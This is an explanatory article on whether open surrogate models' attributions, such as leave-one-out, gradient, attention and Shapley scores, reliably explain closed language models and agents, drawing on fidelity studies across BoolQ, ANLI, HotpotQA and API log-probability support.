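The last term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradients are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, and an inspector would conclude that gender hardly matters.

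Anders and colleagues then trained image classifiers to imitate an original classifier while producing a picture of the number 42 as the explanation for every image. The explanations were close to that picture, yet accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on two sets of small greyscale images and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a set of colour photographs.

They also propose fixing this by keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. That part must be the same for any two models with identical outputs on the data. In the bank's case, it describes how the output changes when income and taxes change together. Similarly, the shop could score the delay and the memory entry as a pair. Finding the directions that lie along the data is difficult, and for the colour photographs it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

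These models were deliberately manipulated, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. An analyst who trains a surrogate honestly has no reason to make its gradients display an image of 42. The theorem also concerns continuous inputs, whereas an agent's history is text, which is discrete.

Policies that behave identically can have different input rankings even without any manipulation. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small neural networks to imitate one expert driver of a simulated taxi, changing only the random seed. A program that explores every reachable state confirmed that 82 of the resulting policies behave identically over five jobs. They then ranked the ten inputs, such as fuel and position, by their average gradients. The paper prints the rankings for 21 of these 82 policies, which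 include nine different orders. The disagreement is fairly mild, since all 21 rankings have the same top five inputs and the same input in first place.

The hidden differences became visible when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five policies that had behaved identically over five jobs and tested them on seven. Their chances of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. A deletion also puts a policy in a situation where no one has compared it with others, so policies that had behaved identically can behave differently there too.

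*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated training runs. Some models with nearly identical predictive performance relied on different inputs, and the random starting weights had more influence than any other source of randomness. Both results come from models trained on the same data, whereas an off-the-shelf surrogate and its target were trained on different data.

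### What a fit of 0.92 leaves out

Analysts often summarise how well a surrogate imitates an agent with a single number, such as R², the share of the variance in the agent's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Even an R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.08, or about 0.28, of the scores' standard deviation. If an agent's refund scores had a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, the typical error would be about 0.85, well above the 0.2 that was enough to reverse the sign in the earlier example.

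The missing 8% can also contain what makes the target worth explaining. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a neural network's linearity score as the R² between its outputs f(x) and those of the linear model g(x) that fits them best:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network had a linearity score of 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared each model's predictions with the actual costs:

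| Model | R² on the actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

The linear imitator lost all of the network's advantage over a simple linear model and did worse than that model. It can't be expected to beat a linear model trained directly on the costs, but the size of the shortfall is notable.

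An imitation can also fit a network equally well on two sets of data but predict better than the network on only one of them. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in Californian areas with middling incomes. The linear imitation had an R² of about 0.65 with the network both there and in the richest tenth of areas. But the imitation predicted prices worse than the network in the middling areas and better in the richest. In the poorest tenth, the R² fell to 0.29.

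Eshbaugh measures how much the imitation misses about insurance costs and house prices, but does not compare attributions. A linear imitator is also much less able to match its target than a language model is. Still, the experiments are a reason not to assume that an imitator with a high fit is suitable for some other purpose.

### When agreement in outputs is enough

Leave-one-out attributions from the surrogate are guaranteed to be close to the target's if the two models' scores are close on the full history and on every version with one part removed. A history with n parts requires n + 1 scores from each model, and if no surrogate score differs from the target's by more than ε, no attribution is off by more than 2ε. But an analyst who has the target's n + 1 scores can compute the target's attributions directly by subtraction. The check is therefore useful only on a sample of histories,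 as evidence about other histories where the analyst will run only the surrogate.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove guarantees for the Shapley value, an attribution method that averages the effect of adding a part over all the orders in which the parts could be added. The method has to score incomplete inputs, and the guarantee depends on how it fills in the missing parts. One version draws them from other records, whether or not they fit with the parts that remain. The two models must then agree on these recombined inputs as well as on the real ones. If they agree to within ε on all of them, their Shapley values again differ by at most 2ε. If the analyst knows only the average error, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of parts grows, with the constant in the bound rising from 2 for two parts to about 105 for twenty.

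The other version replaces each removed part only with values that occur in the data alongside the remaining parts. If the surrogate and the agent agree on real data, their attributions then agree too, and the typical gap in attributions is no larger than the typical imitation error. In the refund case, if the memory entry is removed while the delay remains, the replacement step restores the entry, because every late parcel in the logs has one. If half the logs contain a delay, the memory entry and the delay each get an attribution of 0.75 under both models.

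The surrogate and the target now agree, but the shop still doesn't know what to fix. The delay gets half the credit because it always accompanies the memory entry, even though it has no effect on the target's output. In the terms of the earlier debate, these scores are true to the data but not to the model, so the shop can't tell from them whether clearing the memory store would stop the refunds.

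To support a claim about what an agent's behaviour depends on, the analyst needs some evidence of how the agent itself responds to altered histories. In its catalogue of evaluation metrics, DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, recommends explaining the original model and its imitation on the same inputs and comparing the explanations directly, for instance by counting the top-ranked features they share.

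## Measuring whether two models' attributions agree

To compare two models' attributions directly, you make the same deletions for both and score both on every version. Chlenski and colleagues did this for eleven models, which make 55 pairs. They ran five open models themselves: Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reached the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama-4 Maverick and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter models also have open weights, but they lacked the computing capacity to run them and treated them as closed.

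### A score that an API can supply

Their main test uses BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with an instruction to respond only "true" or "false". A model's score for a prompt x is its log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

Each P is the total probability of nine spellings of the answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". Both terms can be computed using an API that returns the most likely next tokens with their log-probabilities.

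The log-odds also have a simple relation to the model's internal state. Just before it produces a token, a language model has condensed the prompt into one vector, z(x), its last-layer representation. Each token t in the vocabulary has a fixed vector uₜ, and

log P(t | x) = z(x)·uₜ − log Σₛ exp(z(x)·uₛ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every t, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes it:

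ℓ(x) = z(x)·(u_true − u_false) = z(x)·v

The log-odds are therefore linear in the representation z(x). They depend only on how far z(x) extends along v, the direction that separates "true" from "false". Summing over several spellings makes this relation approximate, but the summed score is highly correlated with the score for a single spelling.

### Four measures of agreement

Write Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x∖i) for the leave-one-out attribution of part i, and let m(x, i) be some internal quantity for the same part, such as the attention it receives. With S for the surrogate and T for the target, the measures are:

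| Measure | Definition | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | r² between ℓ_S(x) and ℓ_T(x) | Log-probabilities of both |
| Attribution fidelity | r² between Δℓ_S(x, i) and Δℓ_T(x, i) | Log-probabilities of both |
| Mechanistic fidelity | r² between m_S(x, i) and m_T(x, i) | Weights of both |
| Cross-level fidelity | r² between m_S(x, i) and Δℓ_T(x, i) | Weights of the surrogate, log-probabilities of the target |

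Here r² is the squared correlation, which is 1 if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Prediction fidelity uses one pair of numbers per prompt. The other measures use one pair per part and pool the parts of all prompts, so long prompts count for more. People outside the provider can't measure mechanistic fidelity against a closed target, but they can measure cross-level fidelity, which tests whether an internal signal in the open model indicates what the closed model depends on.

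Six invented histories from the shop show how to compute prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity. Positive log-odds mean a refund is more likely than a status update, and the attributions are for the memory entry.

| History | Agent's action | Log-odds, agent | Log-odds, surrogate | Attribution, agent | Attribution, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Refund | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
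| 3 | Refund | 8 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Status update | −4 | −7 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Status update | −6 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Status update | −8 | −7 | 0 | −1 |

Subtract each column's mean, and call the remaining values a for the agent and b for the surrogate. Then

r² = (Σ ab)² / (Σ a² · Σ b²)

The squared correlation between the surrogate's log-odds and the agent's is 216² / (232 × 228), or 0.88. For their attributions it is 6² / (12 × 12), or 0.25. The surrogate appears to imitate the agent well, but its attributions account for only a quarter of the variance in the agent's.

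Because r² ignores differences in scale, it can compare GPT-4.1, whose log-odds can exceed 30 in magnitude, with Llama-3.1-8B, whose log-odds stay below 10. But a high r² does not limit the fidelity gap. If every surrogate score were twice the target's, r² would still be 1. It would also be 1 if every sign were reversed, so an analyst should check that r is positive.

### Results on 3,270 questions

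Chlenski and colleagues split 3,270 BoolQ prompts, including the instructions and questions, into 27,516 sentences, or about eight per prompt. Each model scored every prompt once in full and once with each sentence removed, for a total of 30,786 scores per model.

Across all 55 pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451, the figures given earlier for outputs and attributions. Prediction fidelity was higher in every pair. For the 30 pairs of an open and a closed model, which are the ones that matter for a surrogate, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. These figures are averages over thousands of prompts, and the paper's prompt-by-prompt study of GPT-4o found large differences that the averages don't show.

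Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced median attribution fidelity to 0.168 overall and to 0.130 for pairs of one open and one closed model. API noise does not explain the drop, because pairs of open models, which return the same scores on every run, also fell from 0.399 to 0.165. A surrogate is therefore much less reliable for highlighting individual words than for picking out a sentence.

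Anyone repeating the procedure has to decide how to handle missing scores. The closed models' APIs listed only the 19 likeliest tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", no spelling of "false" appeared and the log-odds were undefined. Chlenski and colleagues excluded these cases. This left 95% of parts in the median open–closed pair but only 75% in pairs with GPT-4.1, and the excluded parts were those on which the closed model was most confident.

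An alternative is to fill in a very low probability for the missing answer. This lowered the median attribution fidelity of open–closed pairs from 0.404 to 0.165, but the drop was an artefact of the filled-in values, which accounted for 15% of GPT-4.1's attributions and 81% of their variance.

### A floor and a ceiling

Whether 0.451 is low depends on how well two models would agree if neither responded to the content, and on how well a model agrees with itself.

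To estimate the floor, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among the parts and recomputed r², 100 times for each pair. An unrestricted shuffle gives an r² of zero, which is too low a floor. Deleting the question pushes both models away from the answer they gave, so their attributions for it agree regardless of what the question was. A stricter shuffle swaps attributions only between parts with the same role (instruction, passage or question), position and correct answer, and the same answer from each model. It gives an r² of 0.175, almost 40% of the observed figure.

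Nearly all of this floor comes from the question. On passage sentences alone, the floor is 0.017 and the observed attribution fidelity is 0.404, so restricting the comparison to the passage measures agreement about content more cleanly. For an agent's log, the equivalent would be to report the tool results and memory entries separately from the system instructions and the user's request.

The ceiling comes from the five repeat runs mentioned earlier. Suppose a measured attribution is a repeatable signal plus independent noise, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same model. Then ρ is the signal's share of the variance, and the attribution fidelity of two models cannot exceed the product of their values:

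attribution fidelity ≤ ρ_S × ρ_T

The open models' results were identical across repeated runs, so their ρ is 1. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the noisiest, with ρ values of 0.953 and 0.958, so the ceiling for that pair is 0.913, the lowest of any pair. Dividing each pair's result by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455.

Changes to the hosted models could matter more than noise between repeated runs. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but their correlation with outputs collected about two months earlier was only 0.925. An analyst should score the target on full and edited inputs in the same period, because otherwise the attribution may include the effect of an update to the target.

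### One answer at a time

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 isn't quite fair, because the offset between yes and no answers, described earlier, mostly affects prediction fidelity. In an extreme case, the shop's six histories, the two models' log-odds have an r² of 0.88 overall but 0 within both the three refunds and the three status updates. All of the agreement comes from both models giving refunds positive scores and status updates negative ones. For the attributions, r² is 0.25 both overall and within each group.

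Chlenski and colleagues made the same split on BoolQ:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs (of 55) where prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 |
| Both right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
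| Both right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

Most of the gap disappears when the comparison is limited to cases with the same answer, and for "false" the medians are slightly reversed. The reversal is large when both models are also correct, and their agreement on which sentences mattered is then much higher than their agreement on confidence.

The reversal also needs careful interpretation because, within one answer, keeping only the prompts that both models get right discards every score on the wrong side of zero. Correlations tend to shrink when scores span a narrower range, so part of the fall to about 0.2 comes from this selection. Chlenski and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic to read alongside the pooled figures.

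The split still changes the main conclusion. In an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates behavioral fidelity", their name at the time for attribution fidelity. They also called agreement in predictions "necessary but insufficient" for applying a finding about an open model's mechanism to a closed one. Their November 2026 revision limits the first claim to pooled prediction fidelity and reports the reversal in the abstract. The results don't support a general rule that models' predictions agree more than their attributions do. Agreement in predictions doesn't even seem necessary for agreement in attributions, since the pairs in which both models were right had a prediction fidelity of about 0.2 and an attribution fidelity above 0.5.

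Attribution fidelity never exceeds 0.586 in the table, so even when both models are right, one model's attributions typically fail to explain more than 40% of the variance in the other's. The ceiling shows that noise accounts for very little of this.

The shop is in the one-answer situation, because every action it wants to explain is a refund. A surrogate could have a high pooled prediction fidelity just because it distinguishes refund cases from the rest. Pooled prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose among candidate surrogates, since its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 over the 55 pairs, but it can't show that the best candidate is good enough.

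### Family and size

On BoolQ, attributions agreed slightly more between models from the same family (median 0.489) than between models from different families (0.439). Predictions did not agree more within families (0.710) than across them (0.726). Chlenski and colleagues repeated the tests on ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a text and has three rounds of increasing difficulty; WinoGrande, which asks which of two options fills a blank; and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

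| Test | Prediction, all pairs | Attribution, all pairs | Attribution, same family | Attribution, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.489 | 0.439 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.371 | 0.307 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.259 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.077 | 0.167 |
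| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.394 | 0.320 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures are RV coefficients, a counterpart of r² for several log-odds at once, and their size can't be compared with r². The ANLI figures are also less certain for closed models because the APIs left out between 13.5% and 51% of the answer scores, and Chlenski and colleagues filled these in with low values.

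Attributions agree more between models from the same family on every dataset except WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence about surrogates. Only three pairs combine an open model with a closed one from the same family, and all three use Llama-3.1-8B to explain a larger Llama. Their median agreement on BoolQ was 0.450, compared with 0.393 for open–closed pairs from different families. The study includes no open model from the same family as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

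The clearest effect of size appears in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had very low prediction fidelity with all the others. Its log-odds for true and false questions overlap heavily, while those of the larger models form two separate clusters. Among the Qwen models trained to follow instructions, this separation grows with size. In the versions without that training, it stays near zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters.

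Pairs of closed models had the highest attribution fidelity on BoolQ, with a median of 0.521, compared with 0.399 for pairs of open models. The closed models are probably larger generally, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The open group includes the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the closed models' most confident cases were left out because their scores were missing.

### The size and direction of a response

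The linear formula for the log-odds splits an attribution into two factors. Deleting part i moves the representation by Δz = z(x) − z(x∖i), and the attribution is the part of that movement that lies along v:

Δℓ = Δz·v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

‖Δz‖ is how far the representation moved, and the cosine is how closely the movement lines up with the true–false direction. ‖v‖ is a constant for each model. Suppose ‖v‖ is 1 and a deletion moves both models' representations by 10. If the cosine is 0.2 in the first model and −0.1 in the second, the attributions are 2 and −1. Movements of the same size made the first model less likely to answer "true" and the second more likely.

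Two models' vectors cannot be compared directly and may have different numbers of dimensions, so Chlenski and colleagues computed the size of the movement, ‖Δz‖, and the cosine within each of the five open models, then correlated the results across models. The median r² was 0.843 for ‖Δz‖ and 0.201 for the cosine. Most cosines were close to zero, and the largest was about 0.4. Most of each movement therefore has no effect on the answer, and a small difference in direction can reverse an attribution's sign.

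The paper's checks weaken the conclusion that models agree on how much a sentence matters and disagree only on the direction of its effect. Deleting an instruction moves every model's representation a long way, and a shuffle among parts with the same role and position still gives 0.681 for size. On passage sentences alone, agreement falls to 0.599 for size and 0.137 for direction. For the same ten pairs, attribution fidelity on those sentences is 0.394, well above the agreement on direction, so poor agreement on direction does not by itself keep attribution fidelity low. This is probably because a few sentences with large effects dominate the correlation between attributions, while agreement on direction counts every sentence's cosine equally, even if the sentence hardly matters.

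Another check replaces v with a random direction in each model. At the last layer, agreement about the effect of deletions was about 0.11 along random directions, compared with 0.40 along v. So about a quarter of the apparent agreement between open models' attributions is not specific to the answer.

### Attention agrees and predicts little

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one, and people often display them as an explanation. Computing them takes a single pass through an open model and requires no deletions. Averaged over all layers, the attention each sentence receives is very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904 on BoolQ. Even the smallest Qwen model attends to the same tokens as the larger ones, although its predictions and attributions agreed poorly with theirs.

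The same attention average predicts another model's attributions with an r² of only 0.002. One reason is that attention is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that supports "true" from one that supports "false". Ignoring the sign of the attributions raises r² to 0.199. Part of this correlation comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. On passage sentences alone, r² is about 0.13, or about 0.1 after adjusting for sentence length.

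Attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, also agrees closely between models (0.861). But within a single model it is almost uncorrelated with average attention (r² of at most 0.054). Two analysts who summarize attention differently could therefore each produce a map that is stable across models and still disagree about which sentences matter.

Chlenski and colleagues describe an "access-validity inversion", in which signals that require full access to a model are stable across models but predict attributions poorly, while deletions, which require only an API, capture them. This is partly due to the choice of standard, because the attributions used to test attention are themselves measured by deletion. One exception among the full-access signals is the distance that a deletion moves the surrogate's representation. On passage sentences, this distance explains 42.5%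 of the variance in the size of another model's attributions, about three times as much as attention does. An analyst with the surrogate's weights can therefore learn something about how much a sentence matters to the target, but not the direction of its effect.

### From true-or-false questions to agents

All of these tests have a short list of permitted answers. An agent's refund call is a string of many tokens with many possible alternatives, so a pair of log-probabilities can't fully describe the choice. An analyst can label two actions A and B and ask the model to pick one, but the attribution then applies to the model's answer to that question, not to the action itself. Chlenski and colleagues name open-ended text as the next step and expect it to need new scoring functions.

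They also acknowledge the objection that deleting text may create unusual inputs. To test a change that leaves no gap in the text, they used a prompt optimiser to write ten alternative system instructions for 400 of the hardest ANLI questions. They then checked whether each new instruction shifted different models' log-odds in the same way.

The new instructions brought the models' predictions closer together, raising mean r² from 0.385 to 0.480. But the r² between the shifts in their predictions was only 0.092, and a comparable figure for deletions on ANLI is 0.145. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.840, but the r² between their shifts was 0.095. Prompts damaged by deletion therefore don't fully explain the low agreement. It is less clear how much of it is noise, because the five repeat runs covered only BoolQ.

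### What current APIs return

The procedure needs the log-probabilities of at least two answers, and only some of OpenAI's newest models return any. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests can ask for log-probabilities only if the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the procedure can't be used on those two. Even with a model that supports it, if the shop's agent normally reasons before it acts, turning reasoning off changes the policy, and the attribution would describe an agent that the shop doesn't use.

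Support for log-probabilities varies across the GPT-5 series. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return the log-probability of the token they produce. Computing the log-odds also requires the log-probability of the answer the model did not give. In one developer's survey, requests for two or more candidate tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though another developer later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4.

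Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, including scores for the top alternatives to each token. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the feature stopped working overnight for two Gemini 3 preview models. A reply to J_Kvt on the same forum confirms that this is intended for all 3.X models. Claude doesn't provide log-probabilities either, but a script that requests them may run to the end without collecting any, because most unsupported fields produce no error, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

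If the target returns only text, an analyst can ask the same question n times and estimate the probability p of an answer from how often it appears. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). With 100 repeats, the error is 0.2 when p is 0.5 and 1.0 when p is 0.99. Each attribution combines two such errors. Repeating the BoolQ study this way would take about three million requests per model. Many sets of 100 answers would also be unanimous, which would leave the log-odds undefined.

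## Choosing a surrogate: architecture, size and pre-training

An analyst who can't get enough scores from the target to measure attribution fidelity has to choose a surrogate by general criteria, such as model family and size. The usual advice is to use the largest model from the target's family that the analyst can run. The evidence partly supports this, but most experiments compare models that differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

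If the surrogate's imitation error is the same with and without a part, it cancels out of that part's attribution. A difference in design or training between the surrogate and the agent therefore matters only if its effect on the score changes when the part is deleted.

### Tokenisers, templates and context windows

A tokeniser cuts text into the tokens a model reads, and model families usually have their own. One family's tokeniser may split the order number in a refund call into two tokens and another's into six. This need not distort a leave-one-out score for a whole message, because the score compares each model only with itself. But scores for single tokens have no exact counterpart in the other model, so the analyst should score units that both models share, such as sentences or messages. Gradient scores are more easily distorted because they add up a non-negative amount for every token.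 A tool result that the surrogate cuts into many short tokens can score higher for that reason alone.

A chat template is the fixed format that marks which text came from the system instructions, the user or a tool. If the surrogate's template has no place for tool results, the analyst might paste the courier's report into the customer's messages. A surrogate that has learned to follow users and treat tool results only as data may then give the report more weight than the agent does. The analyst should use the surrogate's own template and keep each part in its original role where possible. A quick check is to convert the log in two reasonable ways and compute the attributions for both. If the top-ranked part changes, the ranking depends on the formatting as well as the content.

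Attribution scores can be wrong when the log is longer than the surrogate's context window, the longest input it accepts. Suppose the log has 40,000 tokens and the surrogate accepts 32,000. Software that drops the oldest text to make room leaves out the first 8,000 tokens, so every part in them scores exactly 0, whatever its effect on the agent. Deleting a 3,000-token tool result from the remaining text then lets 3,000 tokens of older text back in, so the tool result's score combines the effect of removing it with the effect of restoring the older text. Using a surrogate whose window holds the whole log avoids both problems. Otherwise, the analyst can choose once which text to leave out, keep it out for every deletion and report that those parts have no score.

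Architectures also differ in how each layer attends to earlier tokens, but similar attention is a poor reason to choose a surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention was nearly the same across the models they tested and predicted almost nothing about the models' attributions.

The context-window error follows from arithmetic. The effects of tokenisers and templates are plausible, but comparing whole models can't isolate them, because the models also differ in training and often in size.

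### Smaller models from the same family

A surrogate smaller than the target can give different attributions because it has memorized fewer facts. If the target learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may barely lower the probability of the answer. A smaller model that didn't learn the fact depends on that sentence and gives it a high score. A small model can also fail to use a clue that matters only in combination with another. How much these effects matter in practice is disputed, and two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions.

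Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, compared three sizes of Llama-2, an open family that Meta trained on a single corpus. They fine-tuned each model separately for two tasks. In the first, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The smallest model was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the largest on the first task and 3 points less on the second.

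They then used LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, to list the three most important words for each model on each test item. They compared lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. With three words per list, one shared word gives 1/5, or 0.2, and two give 2/4, or 0.5.

| Models | Sentence pairs, LIME | Sentence pairs, SHAP | Question pairs, LIME | Question pairs, SHAP |
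|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |

When LIME ranks the words by importance, two models typically share about one of their top three. The overlap stayed low when Rai and colleagues varied the number of top words from one to five. They also compared BERT-base, an older text model, with four smaller versions, and found overlaps of 0.44 to 0.56 with LIME and 0.08 to 0.49 with SHAP. For three sizes of Vision Transformer, an image model, the overlap in the ten most important patches of an image was 0.06 to 0.21.

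To interpret these numbers, we again need a floor and a ceiling. For the text tasks, whose inputs average about 25 tokens, the floor is 0.075, the average overlap between two random choices of three words out of 25. The Llama-2 models therefore agree more than they would by chance.

The highest overlap we could expect is unknown, because LIME's random deletions can produce different lists in two runs on the same model. Rai and colleagues ran their tests three times and found almost no variance in the average overlap, but that average can be stable over a large test set even if the lists for individual items keep changing. The overlap also depends heavily on the attribution method. Between the 70B and 13B models on the same task, it is 0.205 with LIME and 0.574 with SHAP.

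It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from size. Two copies of the 7B model might rely on different words after separate fine-tuning, and the study has no such comparison. If the size ratio were the main cause, the 13B and 7B models would agree most, but with LIME they agree least. The study does show that a shared family and similar accuracy don't guarantee that two models rely on the same words.

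### *AttriBoT*'s small surrogates

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report a much more favourable result in *AttriBoT*, where small models score the answers of a large one. Their main target is Llama 3.1 70B, which answers questions from a supplied text, and the surrogates are Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the 8B model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's, and the 1B model's had a correlation of 0.88. The squared correlations are 0.88 and 0.77.

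The project's goal is narrower than reproducing every score. In their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel write that they "primarily care about accurate recovery of high-attribution outliers". To find these outliers, they take the highest of the target's scores for a text and compute

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation

If G exceeds the threshold for a 5% significance level, the sentence counts as an outlier, and the test is repeated on the remaining sentences. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences, out of about 41 in a typical text, included 85% of the 70B model's outliers. Progressively smaller surrogates recovered fewer of these outliers.

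Having the target rescore those ten sentences costs less than one might expect. The computation for each pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the length of the text. For 41 sentences of equal length, in units of a billion parameters times one sentence, the costs are:

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target scores all 41 sentences | 41 × 40 × 70 | 114,800 |
| 8B surrogate scores all 41 | 41 × 40 × 8 | 13,120 |
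| Target rescores the best ten | 10 × 9 × 70 | 6,300 |

Rescoring reduces the saving from almost ninefold, for the surrogate alone, to 5.9-fold. It can't recover an outlier that the surrogate left out of its ten sentences. The new scores also describe the target's response to a ten-sentence text, which may differ from its response to the full text.

A shop whose API returns only text can't rescore log-probabilities, but it can alter each of the few parts of the log that the surrogate ranks highest, rerun the agent each time, and count refunds. This takes far fewer runs than testing every part of the log.

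*AttriBoT* also shows that choosing surrogates by human labels is risky, because a surrogate can seem better when judged by the labels than when judged by the target. On HotpotQA, which marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer, the methods that used less compute stayed closer to those labels than to the target's own attributions. Cutting compute 300-fold reduced their agreement with the labels by only 10%.

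### How both results can hold

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Suppose a text has 41 sentences and one of them contains the answer. Two models both give that sentence a score of 20, and their scores for the other forty are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the models' scores, which is the measure *AttriBoT* uses, is about 0.91 because the one large score dominates it. Rai and colleagues measure the overlap between the top-ranked sentences, which averages only 0.23 for the top three here because two of each model's three are there by chance.

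The tasks differ too. When a model answers a question from a text, the answer usually depends on a few sentences, and a model that doesn't already know the answer has to use them. When a model compares two short sentences, many words carry overlapping evidence, and models can combine them in different ways. Models also generally agree less about which words matter than about which sentences do, as the BoolQ results showed.

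The task makes a large difference even when the models are almost the same. On BoolQ, the median squared correlation between Llama-3.1-8B and three larger Llamas was 0.450, about half of the 0.88 that the same surrogate reached on HotpotQA. The comparison is inexact because the BoolQ study used the log-odds of "true" and "false", while the HotpotQA study used the log-probability of a written answer.

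That difference may also explain a disagreement about very small models. *AttriBoT*'s guide for practitioners states that models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters can remain faithful even on complex tasks, yet Qwen2.5-0.5B was the worst surrogate on BoolQ. In *AttriBoT*, the surrogate only has to assign a higher probability to an existing answer when the supporting sentence is present, rather than work out the answer itself. Even a weak model can do this if the answer is a name that appears in that sentence, but a yes-or-no judgement gives it no such words to copy.

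An agent's refund call contains both kinds of output. Its log-probability is a sum of two terms:

log p(call | H) = log p(refund tool | H) + log p(order number and amount | H, refund tool)

Suppose deleting the customer's message lowers the second term by 15 in both models, because the order number appears nowhere else. The first term falls by 1 in the agent and rises by 1 in the surrogate. The total attributions, 16 and 14, look close, but the models disagree about whether the message encouraged a refund. An analyst who wants to explain the decision should score the choice of tool separately from the details, because a small surrogate may be good enough for the details but explain the decision poorly.

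The acceptable error also depends on how the attribution will be used. Finding 85% of the outliers may be enough to make a shortlist for testing on the agent, but an overlap of one word in three is far too low for reporting which single word changed a decision.

### Pre-training and post-training

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, determines what information the model has before it processes the log. A surrogate pre-trained on many shops' refund rules may predict a refund for a late parcel whether or not the log contains the rule. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. A complaint might strongly affect an agent post-trained to please customers but have little effect on a more cautious surrogate.

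*AttriBoT* directly tests surrogates whose training differs from the target's. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tried Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as surrogates for Llama 3.1 70B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for Qwen 2.5 72B, so each surrogate came from a different company than its target. They plot the results without listing the values, and conclude that a mismatched surrogate can "degrade performance somewhat" compared with one trained on the same data or distilled from the target, though the methods still worked. The result supports choosing a surrogate from the target's family when one is available, but it does not show that the training data is the cause, because the mismatched models also have different designs and tokenisers.

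The results on BoolQ also show a small advantage for surrogates from the target's family. The highest attribution fidelity, 0.826, was between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two releases of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which are also closely related but differ in size, reached 0.561. A nearly identical model is thus a much better surrogate than one that is only from the same family, but outsiders can rarely get a nearly identical model when the target is closed.

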